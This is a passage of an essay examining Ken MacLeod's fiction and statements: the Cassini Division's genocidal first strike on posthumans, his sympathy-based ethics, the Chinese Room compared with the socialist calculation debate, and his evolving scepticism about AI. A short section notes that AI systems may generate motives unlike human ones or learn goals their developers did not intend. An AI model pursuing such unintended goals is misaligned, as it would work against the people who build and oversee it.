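When MacLeod called in 2014 for striking beings like the Outwarders first, he was replying to Winter, who had told him that some critics thought the novel excused or even glamorised genocide. MacLeod rejected the word "genocide" and said the policy was more like the "total war" strategies of "General Sherman or Bomber Harris". William Sherman led a Union army through Georgia in 1864, destroying railways, crops and property. Arthur Harris directed the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War.

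The comparison fails at an important point, because Sherman and Harris wanted to make an enemy surrender and stopped the destruction once it did, whereas Ellen is trying to kill everyone on Jupiter. Many people condemn what Harris did even so. In Hanson's account of the plot, some of the posthumans there seem reasonable and agree to stop the computer viruses. Then viruses from somewhere on Jupiter seize several ships, and the Division takes this as grounds to kill every mind on the planet, without finding out which of them was responsible. Lias noted that many characters regard this as genocide, and that Ellen comes to agree but goes ahead anyway.

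MacLeod could reply that humans could not trust a surrender by beings so much cleverer than themselves. Sullivan ascribed this reasoning to Ellen, who would suspect even peaceful posthumans because nobody could tell honesty from a patient lie. This is the best argument for striking first, and it applies equally to harmless and dangerous posthumans.

Suppose there is a chance *p* that the posthumans, left alone, will one day destroy humanity, and a chance *q* that a strike will fail and provoke them into doing so. If survival is all that counts, humans should strike only when *q* is smaller than *p*. With *p* at 20% and *q* at 5%, striking is the safer course. With *q* at 50% it is reckless. The more godlike the enemy, the higher *q* must be, so the policy makes least sense against the beings MacLeod had in mind. (The moral that Lias passed on is the same calculation from the posthumans' side.)

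A supporter of the policy would therefore want to attack early, while the posthumans are still weak. But the earliest and safest time is before they upload themselves, when they are still human members of an email list. MacLeod did not suggest attacking people at that stage, and it would be wrong under his view of morality.

The policy also affects *p*. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, described how two sides that would both prefer peace can still go to war because each fears that the other, equally afraid, is about to strike. Similarly, a posthuman with no interest in humans would have a reason to act against them once it learned that they meant to kill it. This matters less in the novel, because the Outwarders have already enslaved people and wrecked Earth's computers. In MacLeod's 2014 statement, however, wanting great power and not caring about humanity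 were enough, even without any such attack.

### What do humans owe to anything else?

The policy rests on a view of morality that MacLeod gave Locus in 2000. He said that morality is based on sympathy, which requires shared emotional capacities, so humans owe non-humans nothing. He borrowed from the Scottish philosophers, who called this sympathy "the moral sentiment", and he thought that without religion people had no other basis for morality.

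MacLeod's own view is easy to confuse with the True Knowledge, because both allow humans to treat aliens and posthumans purely as a practical matter. They differ on what people owe a helpless stranger, such as an old man with no money or friends who can neither threaten nor reward anyone. In the view MacLeod gave in Locus, the old man has a claim on other people because he feels fear and pain as they do, while under the True Knowledge he has one only if somebody finds it in their interest to grant it. MacLeod used the True Knowledge to defend the welfare state, but the Locus view gives a much better reason for looking after the old man.

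The argument is weakest where it moves from shared capacities to the boundary of the species. Even if sympathy *need not* extend beyond the species, it may sometimes do so, and something outside the species may have the same capacities.

The posthuman that ignores humans and harms nobody is the easiest case for MacLeod. If it has no feelings that humans could recognise, then on his premises they have no duty to spare it, but that is not a reason to destroy it. If it is harmless, attacking it brings a risk and no benefit, so by his pragmatic standard humans should leave it alone.

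Animals are a harder case. A dog feels fear, pain and attachment, and MacLeod, who has a degree in zoology and defended evolution in arguments with his parents, would hardly deny that these feelings share an origin with the human ones. David Hume, one of the Scottish philosophers MacLeod was appealing to, imagined creatures living among humans who were too weak to make their resentment felt. He thought we would owe them no justice but would still be bound by "the laws of humanity" to treat them gently.

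MacLeod might say that kindness to dogs is a matter of taste, not a duty. The same could then be said of kindness to foreigners, for whom plenty of people feel very little. To keep duties to all humans, he has to appeal either to the capacities people share, whatever they feel, or to membership of the species. Dogs have some of those capacities. Species membership would also cover newborn babies and people born without normal emotions, but then his argument would no longer depend on sympathy.

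The faithful upload is the hardest case for MacLeod's account of morality. If it has its original's feelings as well as the memories, it has the capacities that sympathy requires, and his account gives it the same claims as any human being. He could exclude it for not being biologically human, but he would need to explain why cells matter if sympathy depends on emotions. Granting uploads these claims would have serious consequences for the Outwarders' war. The Outwarders began as uploaded humans and used copies of other people as slaves, so some of those on Jupiter might be owed rescue.

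MacLeod could avoid the problem by denying that a program feels anything. Most people in the Solar Union believe that uploads feel nothing. So does Ellen, until the Outwarders' technology briefly turns her into an upload and, as Hanson recounts, she discovers that she was wrong. Nobody has had that experience in real life, so MacLeod can still deny that programs feel, if he has grounds for doubting that a machine can have a mind.

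## Does he think machine minds are possible, and how has his view changed?

The Lifeboat Foundation's profile presents MacLeod as doubting that anyone can build strong AI. In his own interviews and blog posts, he has mostly doubted that it would arrive soon. He has agreed that a materialist, who thinks the mind is entirely physical, must accept that strong AI is possible.

In the 1990s MacLeod did not seem eager to take a side on whether machine minds are possible. In Salon's *An engine of anarchy* (1999), he said he hoped the conflicts over machine intelligence in *The Cassini Division* were "satisfyingly unresolved", a comment on the novel that leaves his own opinion open. He was firmer about how people should treat such machines, telling Locus in 2000 that humans have no obligations to non-human entities. That view is compatible with thinking machine minds possible, or even useful. He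 came closest to arguing against them with a hint in his first novel.

### The Chinese Room and the planning office

In his 2015 reply to critics, MacLeod explained the "half-formed hint" he had put into *The Star Fraction*. He thought there might be a deep connection between the economists' case against central planning and the philosopher John Searle's case against strong AI.

Searle published his argument in 1980. He imagined himself in a closed room, knowing no Chinese, with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. The rules are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. The room therefore passes the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if an interrogator who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Yet Searle still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer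 running a program also only matches symbols by their shapes, so he concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. The usual shorthand is that syntax (the rules for handling symbols) does not supply semantics (what the symbols mean).

The economic argument starts from Mises's claim that nobody can plan sensibly without prices. Friedrich Hayek, who had worked with Mises in Vienna, added that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Much of it, such as which machine is about to break or which customer will wait, is hard to write down. Prices convey this knowledge without anybody having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and the people who use tin use less, even if they don't know that a mine has closed. A planning office learns only what people can put on a form, and the facts may change before it works out an answer.

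MacLeod thought Adam Curtis's BBC television series *Pandora's Box* had probably led him to connect the two arguments. The series showed Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. As MacLeod described it, paper came into a room, officials processed it by rule, and more paper went out, without "any necessary connection with the real world". The officials could balance the figures for tractors without knowing whether the tractors worked, much as Searle can answer a question about rice without knowing that it is about rice. According to both arguments, faster clerks and more rules would not help.

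Several years after MacLeod's novel, the economists Peter Boettke and Robert Subrick drew the same parallel between Searle and Hayek in *From the Philosophy of Mind to the Philosophy of the Market*, calling the similarities "previously unnoticed". They used the parallel to explain why many reforms in Eastern Europe failed in the 1990s. Governments had changed the economy's formal rules, its syntax, from plan to market, but had left the underlying social relationships much as they were.

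The parallel fails first because the two arguments have different conclusions. Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect and denies only that it understands them, while Mises and Hayek say the planners' answers will be bad. So Searle's argument, even if sound, gives no reason to expect a computer to plan badly, and the failures of Soviet planning give no reason to think that a computer that answers well lacks a mind.

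Hayek's account of markets also fits badly with Searle's argument. Critics of the Chinese Room often reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man inside it doesn't. Searle rejects this "systems reply", but Hayek needs something like it, because buyers and sellers of tin together respond as if somebody understood the state of the world's mines, even though no buyer does.

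*Boettke, Syntax and the Turing Test*, a reply by Marxists who defend economic planning by computer, concentrates on Searle. It points out that any materialist has to accept that parts which don't understand can make up a whole that does, since single brain cells don't understand Chinese either. Searle had answered the systems reply by imagining that he memorised all the rules, so that the whole system was inside him, and still understood nothing. The Marxists doubt that this is intelligible. It would be very hard to say that someone who could discuss any story in perfect Chinese without consulting a book didn't know the language. This weakens Searle's example but doesn't prove his conclusion false.

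They are less convincing on context, which Boettke says rules and symbols cannot capture. They answer that computers can process programming languages such as Java, in which the meaning of a phrase can depend on definitions elsewhere in the text. But those definitions are only more text, and the planners' problem was that their text no longer matched the world outside it.

Better information might solve that difficulty. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* discusses a pro-capitalist book which predicts that data will replace prices as the economy's chief organising principle. If a computer could use such data to plan well, that would greatly weaken Hayek's objection but not Searle's, since Searle never said the machine would perform badly. MacLeod noted that Trotsky partly agreed with the economists in the early 1930s, when he wrote of a "universal mind" that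 could take in everything at once. Trotsky thought such a mind could draw up a faultless plan, and that the Soviet bureaucrats were wrong to behave as if they had such a mind.

MacLeod did not develop the parallel, and wrote that whether there was anything to it was "well above my pay grade". The hint shows that Searle's argument interested him, but not that he accepted it.

### Always twenty years away

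By early 2007 he had a more definite opinion. He told Velcro City Tourist Board that human-equivalent AI was "very much harder than is supposed" and had been twenty years away for as long as he could remember. He also thought the Singularity's time had passed, calling it an illusion of the dot-com boom that flourished "between the fall of the Wall and the fall of the Towers". In the same answer he credited an Extropian's self-mocking article with coining "the rapture of the nerds", and said "the Rapture for nerds" was his own variation.

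He was friendlier to transhumanism. He was an honorary figurehead of the World Transhumanist Association and, though not active in it, supported its "general outlook". He would accept a life-extending treatment if it were no more trouble than giving blood, having a minor operation or taking pills, but he did not intend to be among the first to try one. He also joked that Extropians never change a light bulb because they would rather sit in the dark until the technology improves.

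In his remark about the twenty years, MacLeod is criticising the forecasters' record. If experts in 1967, 1987 and 2007 all expected a machine mind within two decades, the first two groups were wrong, so there was little reason to trust the third. But the forecast could still come true after failing twice, and twenty years from that interview is 2027.

The next January, in *An AI skeptic writes*, MacLeod (2008) published an email from his friend George Berger, a philosopher who had taught mathematical logic. Berger called AI a "degenerating research program", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a program whose supporters keep explaining away its failures and no longer predict anything new. He thought the field was no closer to strong AI than it had been in the 1950s. But he was equally unconvinced by Searle and others who claimed that strong AI was impossible in principle, and he expected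 technical developments to decide the matter.

MacLeod's clearest statement on whether machine minds are possible came in an exchange with a reader, who replied to him that a materialist cannot really be an AI sceptic. The reader argued that the brain is a machine and produces a mind, so a machine can do it, even if people take a very long time to build another or manage it only by luck. MacLeod agreed, and added that he still wrote novels in which human-level AI arrives much earlier than he thought it would.

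The materialist argument shows that some physical object can have a mind, but not that a computer can acquire one by running a program. Searle accepts the first claim. He thinks understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and he allows that Martians with brains made of a different material might understand things too. So MacLeod could agree with both his reader and Searle.

Another reader, William Stoddard, made a similar point about simulation. A computer can calculate a satellite's orbit, but that doesn't mean the satellite is computing anything. In the same way, a successful simulation of a brain would not show that thinking is a kind of computation. Searle had compared simulated understanding with simulated digestion. The Marxist reply to Boettke answers that a program simulating digestion doesn't digest any food, whereas understanding takes in words and produces words, so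 a program can actually do it. This is a good answer to the question of whether a machine can do a translator's work. It does not help with the Outwarders, because whether an uploaded mind suffers depends on what it feels, and a program could produce the word "ouch" without feeling anything.

MacLeod's readers also disagreed about how well the research was going. Peter Turney, an AI researcher, cited a program that had matched human performance on analogy questions from an American college entrance test by statistically analysing a large quantity of text. Another reader objected that such programs worked only in narrow fields and that nobody ever managed to generalise them. That was a fair description in 2008, but by late 2026 general-purpose systems that had learned largely from text were completing tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day and proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians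 for decades. Berger wanted technical developments to settle the dispute, and these count against his description of the field as degenerating.

MacLeod also came to doubt that science fiction was much of a guide. In a blog post about an after-dinner talk to computer science students, MacLeod (2011) wrote that the genre owed their field an apology because almost all stories about robots and AI had ignored the likely consequences and dealt with "distinctively human-centred themes of labour, slavery, consciousness, identity". He thought *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had similarly skewed views of surveillance, leaving people worried about cameras but relaxed about the records that companies like Google keep of them. If he is right, his own novels are poor evidence about real machines. The same goes for his 2014 advice to strike godlike posthumans first, since such posthumans exist only in fiction.

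### Robots with motives of their own

By 2016 he was discussing what a machine mind might want. His trilogy *The Corporation Wars* (2016 to 2017) takes place in the 32nd century, when sentient robots have revolted against their human masters and corporations bring dead soldiers back to fight. The final volume's characters include AIs that oversee Earth from afar and human minds running in digital simulations, according to *When AI Meets Sci-Fi*, a podcast with MacLeod about the book. The premise resembles the roboticist Hans Moravec's expectation that intelligent machines would spread into space and follow their own path there.

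Discussing the first volume with The Herald, MacLeod said that either somebody would have to hardwire a machine's motives or the machine would generate its own. Motives it generated itself "might well have nothing to do with anything we would find attractive or interesting". This worry fits his view that morality depends on shared emotions, because a mind without those emotions would have no sympathy to restrain it. It also depends on such a mind being possible.

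Hardwired motives are not safe either, since a machine might faithfully pursue a goal that its makers had chosen badly. Today's systems fall somewhere between his two cases, motives that developers write in and motives that the machine invents. Developers train these systems on examples and feedback, and the systems may learn something other than what the developers meant to teach. His worry still applies, because it concerns what the motives are, however the machine acquired them.

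In the same interview he said that his opinions about socialism and libertarianism were now less strong, but this change in his politics has no bearing on what machines can do.

### After ChatGPT

In October 2023, at the World Science Fiction Convention in Chengdu, MacLeod recorded an interview for the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to his blog. When asked whether AI excited him or whether he preferred to wait and see, he answered "a bit of both". He said the science fiction writers of the 1990s "really bought into the hype about AI" and about nanotechnology, and had oversold what either could do in the near future. Yet he had not expected ChatGPT, and he described the real advances as "slow but spectacular". His example was Google Translate. About ten years earlier, he had used it to translate the Russian version of one of his talks back into English, and the result was comically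 clumsy. Now it translated Chinese websites into almost seamless English in a second or two.

In 2023 he didn't think AI could "yet write believable fiction", though it could write "believable lies", and he was shocked at how much rubbish it was putting on the internet. The word "yet" limits his claim to that time. Advances since then are a better test of his 2007 forecast than of this claim, because a computer can check a proof, but readers disagree about what makes a story believable.

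MacLeod found it "really striking" that the big developers kept building AI while warning that it might threaten the human race. He asked what was really going on, but recommended only "a degree of wariness". One possible answer is that each developer believes a rival would build the same thing less carefully. The warnings may also be good for business, because they make the product seem powerful.

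MacLeod said there should be regulation "for sure". But he feared regulation could slow development in open, liberal societies and move it to "less responsible actors", and he thought the right balance would take better statesmanship than the world had. He recalled a British member of parliament who had wanted to ban algorithms.

This fear is a milder form of Vinge's argument that a country which bans AI only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Developers often use the same argument to justify carrying on, so it is awkward for someone suspicious of their motives. The argument works best against rules that would stop the research or greatly slow it. It is much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which takes a careful company little time, and against rules that rival countries also adopt.

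He hoped AI would relieve people of boring work. He had once been a part-time dispatch clerk, retyping the same invoices with different dates, and was glad that nobody had to do that any more. He also suggested that AI might monitor the health of every tree in the park near the convention. Huawei, which had an obvious interest in hearing about such benefits, asked him how technology companies should promote them. He advised honesty, because trust is very hard to recover.

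He was still sceptical in early 2026, when he appeared on a Plutopia News Network podcast whose written summary mentions his "skepticism about today's power-hungry 'AI'". The inverted commas around "AI", which may reflect his tone or the network's, suggest that current systems may not deserve the name. But someone can think that, and object to the electricity they use, without ruling out machine minds.

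### Changes of mind and changes of subject

Taken at face value, the 2023 interview suggests that MacLeod changed his mind twice: he believed the hype in the 1990s, doubted it by 2007, and was later surprised by ChatGPT. The first change is uncertain. When he said "we" had bought into the hype, he may have meant what he and his colleagues wrote more than what they expected. In 2008 he said that AI arrived sooner in his novels than he thought it would in reality, and his interest in the Chinese Room suggests he already had some doubts in 1995.

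The second change is better supported but limited. In 2007 he thought the Singularity's moment had passed, and in 2023 he admitted that real advances had caught him out. He did not say that ChatGPT understood anything or that a Singularity was now likely. His remarks about a machine's motives, regulation and electricity don't address whether machine minds are possible, so they don't show that he changed his mind about that.

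His 2007 forecasts have aged worst. Machines have not matched people at everything, but they have come much closer than he expected, and people are again arguing seriously about the Singularity. This doesn't affect his comparison with religion, which concerns why people find the idea attractive. The progress is also weak evidence about uploading. Developers trained these systems on what millions of people had written, without scanning anybody's brain, so the systems' success doesn't show that anyone could copy a particular person. Nor could it show that the person would survive the copying, because a perfect copy would remember the original's life and sincerely report having survived whether or not the original had died.
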